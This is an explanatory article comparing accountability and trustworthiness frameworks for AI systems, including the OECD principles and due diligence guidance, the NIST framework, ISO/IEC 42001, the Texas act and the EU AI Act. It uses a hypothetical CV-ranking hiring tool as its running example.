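# Accountability and trustworthiness requirements for AI systems: the main frameworks compared

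## What does it mean to hold someone accountable for an AI system?

Rules on accountability and trustworthiness in artificial intelligence (AI) require or urge the organisations that build and use AI systems to answer for what those systems do. Typical duties are to keep records of how a system works, have someone check it, give people reasons for the decisions it helps make about them, and compensate those it harms. The European Union wrote its AI Act for this purpose. Older laws on data protection, discrimination and defective products also apply, and international bodies have issued voluntary principles.

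Hiring is a common use of AI systems. Suppose 1,000 people apply for a job, and the employer ranks their CVs with a tool licensed from a software vendor. A recruiter reads the top 100, and nobody reads the other 900. The applicant ranked 640th gets a rejection email and may never learn that software put her there. Under the AI Act, the vendor is the provider ("developer" in US state laws), and the employer is the deployer, the organisation that uses the system in its own work. The applicant is an affected person.

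Suppose an employer uses a vendor's tool to rank CVs and reads only the top 100. If the tool marks down people who took time off to raise children, each party can deflect blame. The vendor can point out that the employer chose to read only 100 CVs, the employer can say it relied on the vendor's assurances, and the recruiter can say they never considered the applicants ranked below them. According to Hilbert's *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* (2026), the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission found that a real hiring system automatically rejected qualified women over 54 and men over 59 in 2020.

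### Accountability as a relation

*Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), a study of European Union institutions by the political scientist Mark Bovens, offers an influential definition of accountability. Bovens complained that the word had come to resemble "a dustbin filled with good intentions" and proposed defining it narrowly as a relation between an actor and a forum. The actor has a duty to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. The forum can be a court, a parliament, an auditor or a journalist, and it need not be the actor's superior.

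Each of the following examples lacks one part of accountability. If the vendor posts a description of its tool online, that is transparency, which Bovens treats only as a precondition of accountability, because no particular forum has to examine the description. If the vendor answers a rejected applicant's letter only when it chooses to, it is under no duty to answer. If it replies with marketing copy, it has given no justification. If an employer sends yearly hiring statistics to an agency that has no power to query them, there is no dialogue between the two.

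Scholars disagree about whether the definition of accountability should include consequences. Some hold that reporting, justifying and debating are enough. Bovens thinks an actor who must answer differs from one who merely supplies information because the first could face a sanction, even if nobody ever imposes it. He counts fines and damages as consequences, along with a ruined reputation or a forum's power to block a decision. An ombudsman who cannot fine anyone may still obtain redress for a complainant.

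Companies often use "accountability" in a looser sense. In *Two Concepts of Accountability*, Bovens distinguishes accountability as a virtue, a good quality in an organisation or official, from accountability as a mechanism, an arrangement through which a forum can call an actor to account. A vendor that says it is committed to accountable AI is claiming the virtue, but the applicant in 640th place, or anyone acting for her, needs the mechanism to make the vendor answer.

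Bovens had public authorities in mind, so his definition needs more detail before it fits private software firms. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022) draws four questions from it: who is accountable, for what, to whom, and under which circumstances. The paper also argues on moral grounds that people who contributed to a harm through faulty action are candidates for the role of actor, and that those who suffered the harm, or their representatives, deserve a place in the forum. Giving them that place is hard in hiring, because an applicant who does not know about the ranking cannot question it. The UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights concluded in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) that people often do not know when AI affects them.

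### Trust and trustworthiness

Policy documents on AI mention trust almost as often as accountability, and they tend to confuse trust with trustworthiness. *What makes a Good Auditor?* (2009), a lecture by the philosopher Onora O'Neill, distinguishes the two. Trust is an attitude that other people give or withhold, with or without good reason. Trustworthiness is the honesty, competence, reliability and suitable motives that would justify that trust. Opinion polls measure only trust. In a 2007 poll that O'Neill cites, 90% of British respondents said they generally trusted doctors to tell the truth and 18% said the same of journalists, but the figure for doctors doesn't help a patient judge whether a particular doctor is trustworthy.

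An employer that buys a tool for ranking job candidates because 500 other employers use it is copying their trust. Test results showing how often the tool ranks a strong candidate below a weak one would be evidence that it is trustworthy. Outsiders can rarely run such tests, and O'Neill notes that the untrustworthy have good reason to hide it, so people have to rely on indirect evidence, such as audits. On her account, a good system of accountability gives institutions an incentive to behave well and gives non-experts evidence they can use.

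Accountability systems can fail by creating bad incentives or by producing useless evidence. O'Neill illustrates the first with school testing that distorts the education it is meant to measure, and the second with medical consent forms, which protect the hospital but which patients sign without understanding. She also notes that public trust, as measured by polls, fell during decades of stricter accountability, and she suspects that the stricter measures contributed. The coincidence is weak evidence, as she partly concedes, since some of the institutions had behaved badly. Her point about intelligibility is stronger and applies directly to AI, since a rejected applicant may learn nothing from a 200-page technical file that satisfies a regulator.

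O'Neill was talking about people and institutions. A ranking tool has no honesty or motives, so "trustworthy AI" has to mean something less, that the system has properties that justify relying on it. The European Commission's High-Level Expert Group on AI listed seven requirements in its 2019 guidelines, as summarised in *Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025): human oversight, technical robustness, privacy, transparency, fairness, social and environmental well-being, and accountability. Accountability fits poorly with the others because it is a relation between people or organisations, while they mostly describe the system or its effects. Cooper and colleagues object to the phrase "accountable algorithms" on similar grounds, arguing that it shifts responsibility onto the technology and away from its developers, owners and operators.

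### Opaque models and many hands

In older rule-based software, a programmer could find the rule in the code that produced a result. A neural network, the kind of program behind most current AI, stores what it has learned as a large matrix of numerical weights. Engineers can run test cases and observe the results, but they can't read the weights as rules. A vendor may therefore be able to show that changing one line of a CV moves an applicant up 50 places, but not explain exactly why she ranked 640th.

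Opacity is less of an obstacle to judging patterns. Anyone with access to enough rankings can count how many women reach the top 100. Hilbert cites a pooled analysis of 151 independent audits of algorithms, which found roughly 8–10% of recommendations potentially harmful. The auditors could count these without understanding how the models worked. The same method can be used on hiring tools, although the rate may not carry over.

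The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum warned in 1996 that computers were eroding accountability, and she listed four barriers: "many hands", where so many people contribute to a harm that nobody can easily say who is to blame; the treatment of errors as unavoidable "bugs"; the habit of blaming the computer; and software companies that own their products but disclaim liability for them. Cooper and colleagues, including Nissenbaum, later applied all four to machine learning.

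In the hiring case, the people involved are easy to list. Someone at the vendor decided what a "good candidate" is, perhaps someone who resembles past employees who were promoted. Someone else assembled the CVs the tool learned from. The vendor may have started from another company's language model, itself the work of hundreds of people, and its engineers picked the final version because it scored best on average. The employer then set the cut-off at 100. A bias in the old CVs can grow at each later step, even if no single step looks like misconduct. If the vendor promised 94% accuracy, it can also excuse any particular mistake as one of the expected 6%. Cooper and colleagues nonetheless regard tracing such harms as a solvable technical problem rather than a limit on what anyone can know.

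Forums faced the problem of many hands long before AI, and Bovens describes four ways around it. A forum can hold to account the organisation as a whole, the person at the top, every member, or each individual in proportion to what they did. The last is the fairest and the most laborious. Courts and regulators often choose the first, because then they don't have to work out which official did what. Most AI rules likewise put duties on companies. Regulators then don't have to divide responsibility within a firm, but it still has to be divided between firms, which is why the AI Act assigns separate duties to providers and deployers.

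Contracts can undo such a division. The Joint Committee on Human Rights found that developers in the United Kingdom have far too much freedom to pass liability on to deployers, who often have fewer resources and are worse placed to spot the risks. Experts also tend to place responsibility on developers. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 specialists rated how responsible different groups were for dealing with 24 risks, on a scale from 1 to 5. One group was developers of general-purpose AI models, which can perform many tasks and are built into other firms' products. Their median rating was 4 or 5 on nearly every risk, while that of affected people was 2 or 3 on most. The specialists agreed less about which groups belonged in the middle of the scale.

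### The responsibility gap

Some philosophers think there may be no right person to hold responsible for an AI system's behaviour. Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, starts from the principle that people can fairly be held responsible only for what they can control. With an ordinary machine, control passes from maker to user along with the operating manual. The user is responsible if a candle burns down the house in normal use, but the manufacturer is responsible if it explodes. This division fails for a machine that goes on learning after its sale, because its behaviour comes to depend on experience that neither party chose or could foresee. Matthias imagines a self-adjusting lift that strands an executive on the 34th floor for half an hour, so that the company loses a deal. Neither the manufacturer nor the building's owner could have predicted this. Society must then either give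 up such machines, which Matthias considers unrealistic, or accept a gap where no one can be held responsible under traditional ideas of responsibility.

One reply rejects the principle that responsibility requires control. Johnson (2014), in *Technology with No Human Responsibility?*, points out that societies already hold people responsible for outcomes they could not control, most plainly through strict liability, which requires defendants to compensate for harm even if they were not careless. Other writers she discusses add that engineers take on responsibility for risky products as part of their profession. In her view, practices that people can develop, rather than the nature of a technology, determine who is responsible for it.

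Another reply, from Hilbert, accepts the principle but denies that people have lost control. Hilbert argues that they make deliberate choices at every stage of machine learning: what goal the system optimises, what data it learns from, where a company deploys it and how it is monitored afterwards. In Hilbert's clearest example, someone chose to have a US health-care algorithm use patients' past costs as a stand-in for their medical needs. This choice unintentionally steered extra care away from Black patients, who were sicker than white patients with the same access to that care.

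Accountability in Bovens's sense requires an answer, and people can owe one even for conduct that turns out to be blameless. One of Matthias's own examples helps his critics here. He describes a system that detects lung cancer in places without a pathologist, which its designers tuned to risk false alarms rather than miss tumours. He concludes that the designers did the best they could and cannot fairly be blamed for a false alarm. He may be right, but they can still explain why they tuned it that way, and a health authority can explain why it bought the system.

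The replies work well for the hiring tool, where the employer decided that 900 CVs would go unread, but less well for AI agents, programs that pursue tasks with little supervision. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) warns that such agents may operate at scale with no responsible person or company behind them, and suggests ways to hold the agent itself, or its owner if one can be found, to account. Hilbert also concedes four unsolved problems: dividing responsibility among many contributors, proving fault inside an opaque model, dealing with harms that appear only after deployment, and finding remedies that keep up with the technology. Matthias has since emphasised power, telling The Irish Times (2023) that closing the gap means tackling companies like Google and Apple.

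### Law, soft law and technical standards

Requirements differ in whether and how they can be enforced. A court or regulator can enforce binding law. Soft law consists of principles and guidance that no court enforces directly, such as the expert group's 2019 guidelines. Technical standards are detailed specifications, for instance of how to manage risk or test a system. Organisations generally adopt them voluntarily, but a law can give them more weight. Under the AI Act, a company that follows a harmonised standard, a European standard written to support the legislation, is presumed to comply with the legal requirements the standard covers.

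Soft law often comes before binding law. The 2019 guidelines laid the groundwork for the AI Act, as Verma and colleagues recount. Governments also use both at once. In 2024, Australia proposed mandatory safeguards for high-risk AI while keeping voluntary ethics principles for all AI. Most soft law is weak at the last step of Bovens's test, since a company that ignores it faces no penalty, though it may lose customers. An employer can refuse to buy a ranking tool from a vendor that does not follow a given standard. It can also write the standard into the contract, and a court will then enforce it as a promise.

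When a rule applies matters as much as its legal force. Some rules require the provider to test a system, write up the results and sometimes obtain a certificate before anyone uses it. Others apply only after harm, when a victim complains or sues. Bovens uses "accountability" only for the later stage, when an actor explains what it has already done, and classes advance orders and regulations as control. In practice the two overlap, because a regulator that can demand the test results and block a sale is already acting as a forum, and companies that expect to be judged later change their conduct early.

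Remedies after harm depend on someone noticing the harm and proving it, which is hard for 900 people who received the same rejection email. Advance duties protect those people without requiring them to act, but also burden the makers of harmless tools and miss problems that emerge only in use.

### Audit, documentation, explanation and liability

Four instruments recur in nearly all the frameworks, whatever their legal force. Each supplies a different part of the relation that Bovens described.

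| Instrument | What it involves | In the hiring example |
|---|---|---|
| Documentation | Records of how the provider built and tested the system, and logs of its operation | The vendor keeps its test results; the employer keeps the rankings |
| Audit | An examination against stated criteria, by an organisation's own staff or by outsiders | An auditor compares how often men and women reach the top 100 |
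| Explanation | Reasons for a decision, addressed to the affected person | The employer tells applicant 640 what part the ranking played |
| Liability | A legal duty to compensate for harm | A court orders the vendor, the employer or both to pay |

Auditing a system is different from explaining its decisions. Verma and colleagues define auditability as a system's capacity to be independently evaluated against set standards, whether or not anyone can explain its individual outputs. An auditor could find that the ranking tool treats men and women alike overall, while applicant 640 still has no idea why she was rejected. She may also receive a clear and accurate reason, such as a gap in her employment history, but have no way of knowing that such gaps kept most of the mothers out of the top 100.

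## What do the OECD and other voluntary frameworks ask for?

Several international bodies and governments ask companies to keep records that others can audit and to give explanations that people can understand, but they don't require either. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of 38 mostly wealthy countries, adopted the first intergovernmental standard of this kind, a set of AI principles, in 2019 and last revised it in 2024. A longer OECD guide, published in 2026, explains how companies can apply the principles. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has its own framework, and companies can hire an outside body to certify them against an international standard, ISO/IEC 42001.

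### The OECD AI Principles

The OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019) contains five principles:

- Inclusive growth, sustainable development and well-being: AI should benefit people and the planet, for instance by reducing inequality.
- Rule of law, human rights and democratic values, including fairness and privacy: organisations should build in safeguards such as human oversight.
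- Transparency and explainability: people should know when they are dealing with AI and be able to understand and challenge its output.
- Robustness, security and safety: systems should work properly even under foreseeable misuse, and people should be able to override, repair or retire them.
- Accountability: organisations should answer for how their systems work and for respecting the other four principles.

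Under the explainability principle, organisations should give plain information, "where feasible and useful", about the data, factors or logic behind an output, so that the people affected can understand it. They should also give people harmed by the output enough information to challenge it. The "feasible and useful" condition applies only to the first recommendation, although both depend on the context and the state of the art. A vendor that cannot say exactly why an applicant ranked 640th could therefore still be expected to help her contest the result, perhaps by telling her what the software read and where to send an objection.

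Under the accountability principle, organisations should ensure traceability "in relation to datasets, processes and decisions made during the AI system lifecycle", so that people can analyse the system's outputs and answer inquiries about them. The 2024 revision moved traceability and risk management into this principle and expanded both. The principle is incomplete by Bovens's definition because it does not specify to whom organisations are accountable and attaches no consequence to a failure.

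The principles are also slightly unclear about whom they cover. They address "AI actors", who play an active role in a system's lifecycle, including those who deploy or operate it. The vendor plainly qualifies, but the employer is a harder case because the text elsewhere lists "AI system users" separately. Governments that adhere to the principles make a political, not legally binding, commitment to do their best to implement them. According to the OECD's *Evolving with innovation*, 47 jurisdictions have endorsed the principles, including the European Union.

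### Six steps for companies

The OECD published its *Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI* in February 2026. Due diligence here means continually identifying and preventing harm that a company may cause or be connected with, and remedying harm that has already occurred. The guidance is voluntary and addresses three groups of companies: those that supply inputs such as data, computing power, chips and investment; those that design, develop, deploy or operate AI systems; and those that use AI systems in their own business. The vendor of the ranking tool belongs to the second group and the employer to the third, so the guidance clearly covers users as well. Small firms should also carry out due diligence, in proportion to their size and the severity of the harm.

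The OECD and the AI Act use "deploy" differently. In OECD usage, deploying a system means making it available for others to use, so the vendor deploys the tool. Under the AI Act, the deployer is the employer using it.

Step 1 is to build responsible conduct into company policy and management. The employer would put a senior manager in charge of the ranking tool, give its board responsibility for AI overall, and decide in advance how much risk it will tolerate. It would also ask vendors about their practices before buying.

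In step 2, a company makes a rough survey of its risks and investigates the worst ones in depth. The OECD lists CV-sorting software as a potentially high-risk use, so an employer should investigate it in depth. Companies should rank risks by likelihood and severity. Severity depends on how grave the harm is, how many people it affects, and whether it can be undone. A biased ranking of CVs can deprive someone of a job, affects hundreds of applicants for each vacancy, and is hard to reverse once the employer has hired someone else.

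The company must also work out whether it caused a harm, contributed to it substantially, or is only directly linked to it through a business partner. In one OECD example, a firm sells software for monitoring workers to a company that was reportedly fined for union busting, and the buyer uses it to dismiss union organisers. The seller contributed to the harm because the software's intended use was likely to cause harm, the software lacked safeguards, and the buyer had a bad record. In a second example, a university obtains the same software for a productivity study and secretly monitors its own staff. The seller did not contribute in this case because neither the stated purpose nor the customer gave it reason to expect harm.

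On this reasoning, a vendor whose tool marks down applicants with career breaks probably contributes to the harm when an employer uses the tool as intended. The employer, which set the cut-off at 100, may well be causing the harm. A bank that lent the vendor money may be only directly linked to it. In another OECD example, a company buys medical images from a supplier whose labelling staff suffer psychological harm. If the company keeps buying and does nothing, it may go from being directly linked to the harm to contributing to it.

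Step 3 is to stop, prevent or reduce the harm. The vendor would check its training CVs for errors and gaps, document its data, code and tests, and prepare explanations of the main factors in a ranking or of why a similar applicant did better. The OECD accepts that explainability can reduce accuracy, because it may require limiting the variables to a number people can follow. The employer would test the tool independently where it can, consult workers' representatives, and consider disclosing that software informed its decisions. If the vendor refuses to fix the tool's penalty for career breaks, the employer should apply pressure through contract terms or the prospect of future orders. It should drop the vendor only as a last resort, or when the harm is severe enough.

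Steps 4 and 5 cover checking and reporting. After each software update, the two companies might compare how often men and women reach the top 100, and the employer would periodically review the vendor. Both would publish the significant risks they found and what they did about them, subject to commercial confidentiality.

In step 6, remedy, a company that caused or contributed to a harm should try to put the person in the position she would have been in without it. For a rejected applicant, that could mean having someone review her CV again, or compensation if the job is no longer available, along with an apology and a change to the tool. A company that is only directly linked to the harm should press the responsible business to provide a remedy.

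### Arguments over the guidance

OECD Watch, which represents civil society groups at the OECD, lobbied for a stronger text for two years and was disappointed by the result. Its main complaint is that the guidance neither lists the many harms AI can do to human rights, workers, competition and the environment nor explains them with detailed examples. It also objects that the text does not single out governments as users of AI, and as potential misusers in repressive states. According to Petterson's *Analysis of the OECD Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI*, the trade unions' advisory committee to the OECD made a similar criticism and wanted concrete recommendations on labour rights and an acknowledgement of collective bargaining.

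The OECD chose this "risk-agnostic" approach so that the guidance would not go out of date and each company could identify its own priorities. That is reasonable for a document meant to cover chip makers, banks and hospitals. It is less helpful to an employer with no experience of AI, which learns that CV-sorting is risky but gets no list of what commonly goes wrong with it. The approach also makes it easier for companies to overlook problems they would rather not find.

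Even so, OECD Watch calls the guidance useful, mainly because it emphasises consultation with affected people and covers matters that many other AI standards miss. Remedy is the clearest example. The OECD's table of related provisions in other frameworks has no entry for the AI Act, NIST's framework or ISO/IEC 42001 under step 6, which deals with remedy. Petterson says the guidance is the only government-backed framework to cover the whole AI value chain, and argues that companies should use it despite its faults. According to the OECD, all its members, 17 partner governments and the EU support the guidance.

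The OECD also argues that responsible companies gain a competitive advantage by winning the trust of investors and customers. Its evidence for investor pressure is modest. A coalition of investors approached companies that had no published AI principles, which helped persuade 14 more to announce some in 2023, bringing the total to 47 of the 150 companies in the benchmark. Announcing principles takes little effort, and the figures don't show whether any company changed a product.

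### Complaints to National Contact Points

Unlike most voluntary standards, the guidance is backed by a complaint procedure. It expands on the OECD Guidelines for Multinational Enterprises, a set of recommendations from governments to companies, first issued in 1976. Every government that adheres to the Guidelines must set up a National Contact Point, an office that promotes them and handles complaints. The OECD's *National Contact Points for Responsible Business Conduct* (2026) counts 52 of these offices. Any person or organisation can complain about a multinational operating in or from the office's country, even if the conduct took place elsewhere.

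The office decides whether a complaint deserves further examination. If it does, the office offers to help the two sides reach an agreement, usually through mediation, and then issues a final statement, often with recommendations. Some offices also rule on whether the company observed the Guidelines. No office can fine a company, order it to pay compensation or force it to take part. OECD Watch (2024) advises complainants to make the complaint part of a broader strategy. In Bovens's terms, the office is a forum that can ask questions and sometimes pass judgement, but it relies on a company's concern for its reputation.

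The offices received 120 complaints in 2025, more than double the previous record. They closed 56 cases that year, 30 of which they had accepted, and helped the parties reach seven agreements. The offices accepted 39% of complaints from individuals, compared with 63% from trade unions and 86% from non-governmental organisations. The trade union and non-governmental organisation figures are based on only 8 and 14 cases, but a rejected applicant would probably do better with an organisation's support. Cases took 883 days on average, about twice the recommended time.

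Follow-up is weak as well. The offices had planned to check on 16 of the cases they concluded in 2024, but they reported following up on recommendations in only six cases in 2025. Companies had carried out every recommendation in two of those six cases and none in two others.

At least one complaint has dealt with automated decisions. In April 2021 a trade union, the International Alliance of App-Based Transport Workers, complained to the Dutch office about Uber. According to the OECD's case database, the union alleged, among other things, poor due diligence over drivers' earnings and how Uber blocked and deactivated drivers. The parties could not agree on terms for mediation. In May 2025 the office found that Uber's deactivation practices fell short on transparency, non-discrimination and grievance procedures, particularly given the risks of algorithmic decision-making and alleged racial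 bias. It also criticised how Uber handled drivers' pay and consulted drivers.

The Dutch office reached these findings under the general Guidelines, nine months before the OECD published its AI guidance. Future complainants can use the guidance to argue what a company should have done, and the OECD says the offices' role in AI cases may evolve. In its *Annual analysis of community and NGO-led National Contact Point complaints* (2026), OECD Watch credits many complaints with contributing to remedies or changing business practices. But it also finds that the offices perform unevenly, and concludes that voluntary standards alone do not make companies act responsibly.

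### The NIST framework

NIST, a US government agency, published its AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023. The framework is voluntary and has no complaint procedure. It has four functions, called Govern, Map, Measure and Manage. An organisation governs by setting policies and assigning responsibility, and maps by working out what a system is for and whom it could affect. It then measures the risks and manages them by deciding which to deal with first. In the hiring example, mapping might identify parents with career breaks as a group at risk. Measuring would show how many places a break moves them down the ranking, and managing could mean removing the penalty or giving up the tool.

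The framework also names seven characteristics of a trustworthy system. The first is validity and reliability, meaning that the system does its job correctly and consistently. The system should also be safe to use and able to withstand attacks and recover from failures. Two more characteristics are accountability with transparency, and output that people can explain and make sense of. The last two are protection of privacy, and fairness, which includes keeping harmful bias under control. NIST treats validity and reliability as the foundation, since a tool that cannot recognise good candidates is useless even if it protects their data well. It treats accountability and transparency as relevant to all the others. The characteristics can conflict. If the vendor deletes every applicant's sex to protect privacy, it will be harder to check whether the tool disadvantages women.

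NIST sets no minimum standard and leaves each organisation to choose its own tolerance for risk. An employer could work through all four functions, find that the tool ranks mothers lower, and decide to accept that. The decision would not by itself contradict the framework, though it might break discrimination law.

In July 2024 NIST added a profile for generative AI, which applies the framework to systems that produce text, images and other content. A year later the White House's AI Action Plan called for revising the main framework to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion. This would affect a whole category of the 2023 text, which covers diversity, equity and inclusion in managing AI risk.

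### What an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers

The International Organization for Standardization and the International Electrotechnical Commission published ISO/IEC 42001 in December 2023. An independent certifier can check whether an organisation's AI management system, meaning the policies, roles and routines through which it handles AI, meets the standard. As the OECD's comparison shows, the standard's main clauses run from leadership and planning to performance evaluation and improvement. An annex adds controls on matters such as impact assessment, data quality, logging and incident reporting.

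A vendor with a certificate has therefore shown that it has a process for assessing how its tool affects people, but not that the tool treats men and women alike. Two certified vendors could sell ranking tools of very different quality. A certificate also covers only the activities within its stated scope, so the employer should check that these include the ranking tool. The certificate's value also depends on how rigorous and independent the auditor is.

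### How voluntary frameworks gain legal force

Contracts are the most direct route. Freshfields' *OECD Publishes Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI* (2026) describes how companies can pass the OECD's expectations on to business partners through contract terms, training and pre-purchase checks. The employer can sue a vendor that breaks such terms, but the applicant usually cannot, because she is not a party to the contract. An employer that is satisfied with the tool has little reason to sue on her behalf.

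Procurement also puts this pressure on companies that have never been sued. The OECD observes that business customers increasingly consider AI risk management when they buy, and public bodies can do the same. If a city council accepts bids only from vendors with an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, the standard is in practice compulsory for any vendor that wants the contract.

NIST's framework is voluntary, but a vendor that advertises its compliance and ignores the framework in practice risks a claim for deception under US consumer protection law.

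Legislators also borrow from voluntary frameworks. The AI Act's definition of an AI system closely follows the OECD's, and the EU's Corporate Sustainability Due Diligence Directive makes much of the OECD's general due diligence procedure mandatory for very large companies. In 2025, 18 National Contact Points took part in or advised on policies and regulations that refer to OECD standards on business conduct. After the Uber findings, IAATW's *Landmark Statement by the Dutch Government Recommends Uber Address Issues with Wages* (2025) urged the International Labour Conference to use the Dutch recommendations when drafting new labour standards. But the OECD warns companies not to rely on its AI guidance as a blueprint for legal compliance.

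A legislature can also give a defence in court to companies that follow a voluntary framework. Texas has done this in its Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, which took effect on 1 January 2026. Mayer Brown's *Global Privacy Watchlist* (2026) describes it as a law, enforced by the state's attorney general, with stiff penalties for specific prohibited practices. The Act prohibits developing or deploying an AI system with the intent to discriminate unlawfully against a protected group. A difference in outcomes between groups is not enough on its own to prove that intent.

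Under the Act, a defendant escapes liability if it discovers its own violation in certain ways, including through an internal review, provided that it substantially complies with NIST's generative AI profile or another recognised risk management framework. For example, a vendor that substantially complies with such a framework can raise the defence if its review reveals that an engineer deliberately set the ranking tool to mark down women. Adopting the framework without finding the violation would not be enough for this version of the defence, although the Act also protects companies that discover violations through testing or outside feedback.

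Because the Act refers to the most recent version of NIST's profile, NIST, a federal agency, can change what a Texas company must do to qualify for the defence without a vote in the Texas legislature. The defence applies only to actions under this Act, so a woman whom the tool marked down could still bring a claim under federal employment discrimination law. The vendor's compliance with NIST's profile would not automatically defeat that claim.

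## Which AI systems and organisations do the binding laws cover?

Most binding AI laws cover only certain uses of AI, and hiring is usually one of them. The EU's AI Act has the widest reach. South Korea has had a general AI law since January 2026. From 1 January 2027, Colorado and California will regulate software that helps make important decisions about people. Japan's law carries no penalties, China has several narrower sets of rules, and the United Kingdom relies on laws it wrote for other purposes.

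### From seven requirements to risk tiers

Most governments first responded to AI with ethics guidelines and recommendations, whereas the EU opted for binding rules, as Smuha notes in *Introductory Note to Regulation 2024/1689*. The EU had started with guidelines too. Its expert group meant the seven requirements of 2019 to apply to every AI system, whether it filtered spam or detected cancer. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2024), known as the AI Act, instead sorts systems by risk:

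- **Banned practices** include social scoring and inferring people's emotions at work or school, except for medical or safety reasons.
- **High-risk systems** carry the Act's main duties, such as risk management, documentation and human oversight.
- **Systems that need disclosure** include chatbots, which must make clear that they are machines, and software that produces deepfakes.
- **All other systems** carry almost no duties under the Act.

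General-purpose AI models have separate rules, which are stricter for models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its developer used more than 10²⁵ computing operations to train it.

The Act turns most of the seven requirements into duties for high-risk systems. Human oversight, robustness and transparency each have their own article. Privacy and fairness appear mainly in the rules on data, which require the vendor of a ranking tool to check its training CVs for biases that could lead to discrimination. Accountability became duties to keep records and manage quality, with fines for failing to do so. The Act mostly leaves social and environmental well-being to voluntary codes of conduct.

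Adding a feature can move a product between tiers. A tool that ranks CVs is high-risk. If the vendor adds a feature that scores applicants' emotions in video interviews, that feature is banned, because the European Commission interprets the ban's term "workplace" to include recruitment.

### What counts as high-risk

The European Commission's *Article 6* page sets out two ways an AI system can become high-risk. One is based on product safety law and applies when EU law requires a third party to assess a product, such as a lift or a medical device, before sale, and the AI system is either that product or a safety component of it.

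The other route is through Annex III, which lists uses in eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services such as credit and public benefits, law enforcement, migration, and courts and elections. Only the specific uses listed count. In employment, these include targeting job advertisements, filtering applications, evaluating candidates, deciding on promotion or dismissal, and monitoring workers. The list therefore covers a tool that ranks CVs but not one that only books interview rooms.

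Article 6(3) exempts some systems that are on the list. The system must pose no significant risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, and it must do one of four limited jobs:

- perform a narrow procedural task, such as converting CVs to a common format;
- improve work that a person has already finished, such as the wording of a recruiter's report;
- detect patterns in past decisions, such as a recruiter whose scores have drifted from her usual standard, without replacing her judgement;
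- prepare for an assessment, for instance by translating applications.

The exemption never applies to a system that profiles people, which means automatically processing their personal data to evaluate things such as their performance at work. The ranking tool does this, so its vendor can't use the exemption even if it describes the ranking as preparation for a recruiter's decision.

Providers decide for themselves whether they qualify, which gives them an incentive to say they do. They must write down their reasoning before selling the system, and a regulator can ask to see it. They must also register the system in an EU database. The Commission proposed abolishing this registration in 2025, but lawmakers kept it in a shorter form.

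The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI* (2026), published in May, are not binding; only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. Osborne Clarke's *European Commission publishes draft AI Act guidelines on high-risk classification* (2026) warns that the exemption could be narrower than many providers expect. Arthur Cox's *EU AI Act* (2026) says that, under the draft, having a person involved does not change a system's classification.

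### Provider or deployer?

The provider has most of the duties for a high-risk system, because it controls how the system works. The vendor, as provider, must test and document the ranking tool and complete a conformity assessment before selling it. The employer, as deployer, must follow the vendor's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the tool, keep its logs and tell applicants it is using the tool. Importers and distributors have lesser duties under the Act.

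The EU AI Act covers providers anywhere in the world that sell a system in the EU, and foreign providers and deployers if people use the system's output there. It therefore covers a Texas vendor that ranks applicants for a Dutch employer. The Act exempts systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes, and systems developed solely for scientific research.

An employer can become a provider without meaning to, and the European Commission's *Article 25* page lists three ways. The employer can put its own name on a high-risk system already on the market, although the parties can allocate the duties differently by contract. It can substantially modify such a system, which could include retraining the ranking tool on its own promotion records if the vendor's original assessment did not foresee this. It can also change the purpose of a system that was not high-risk so that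 it becomes high-risk.

The third way matters most for ordinary employers. Suppose a personnel manager sets up a general-purpose chatbot to rank the 1,000 CVs. The chatbot's maker did not sell it for hiring, so the employer has probably changed its purpose. The employer would then take on all the duties of a provider, though few employers could document how someone else trained the underlying model.

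The original provider must normally help in such cases. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act, defined this help as giving the new provider enough documentation to assess compliance, telling it about known limitations and failures, and giving it technical access for testing. But the original provider does not have to help if it has clearly specified that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. A chatbot company could put such a clause in its terms of use, and the employer would then lack the information needed to fulfil its duties.

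The amendment also strengthened the rules for companies further up the supply chain. If the ranking tool's vendor builds on another company's language model, the two must agree in writing on what information and access the vendor will get. This applies even if the model is free and open-source. Breaking these rules can now lead to a fine.

### Does acceptable risk make a system trustworthy?

Laux, Wachter and Mittelstadt (2023) argue in *Trustworthy artificial intelligence and the European Union AI act* that the EU confused trustworthiness with acceptable risk. They examined the 2021 proposal, in which the Commission promised trustworthy AI but in practice judged systems by whether their remaining risks were acceptable. The final Act kept this test for high-risk systems.

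One of their three main complaints is that the Act largely leaves the developer, which wants to sell the product, to decide what is acceptable, although that is partly a moral question. For example, the vendor might find that a career break lowers an applicant's ranking by 80 places on average, reduce this to 15, and judge the remaining drop acceptable. Mothers who apply for the job would have no say in that judgement.

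The second complaint from Laux and his co-authors is that it is futile to label a complex system trustworthy before it reaches the market, because they think developers and institutions must maintain trustworthiness through repeated checks, communication and accountability. Their third complaint is that the EU wanted to increase public trust so that people would use AI more. The Act might not increase trust, and if it did, people might trust systems that did not deserve it.

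The paper reviewed research on AI in public institutions, so its findings about citizens' trust may not carry over to private employers. Lawmakers also later changed the proposal. The 2021 text defined no role for the people a system makes decisions about, but the final Act lets them complain to a regulator and, in some cases, demand an explanation. Like the proposal, the Act also requires providers to monitor high-risk systems after sale, which partly provides the continuing checks that the critics want.

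Another paper, *How the EU AI Act Seeks to Establish an Epistemic Environment*, offers a more favourable reading. On this view, the Act uses risk to assign stand-ins for trustworthiness, such as the CE marking that a provider puts on a high-risk system to show that it conforms to the law. A buyer can use the mark as a shortcut for judging trustworthiness because regulators oversee the process behind it.

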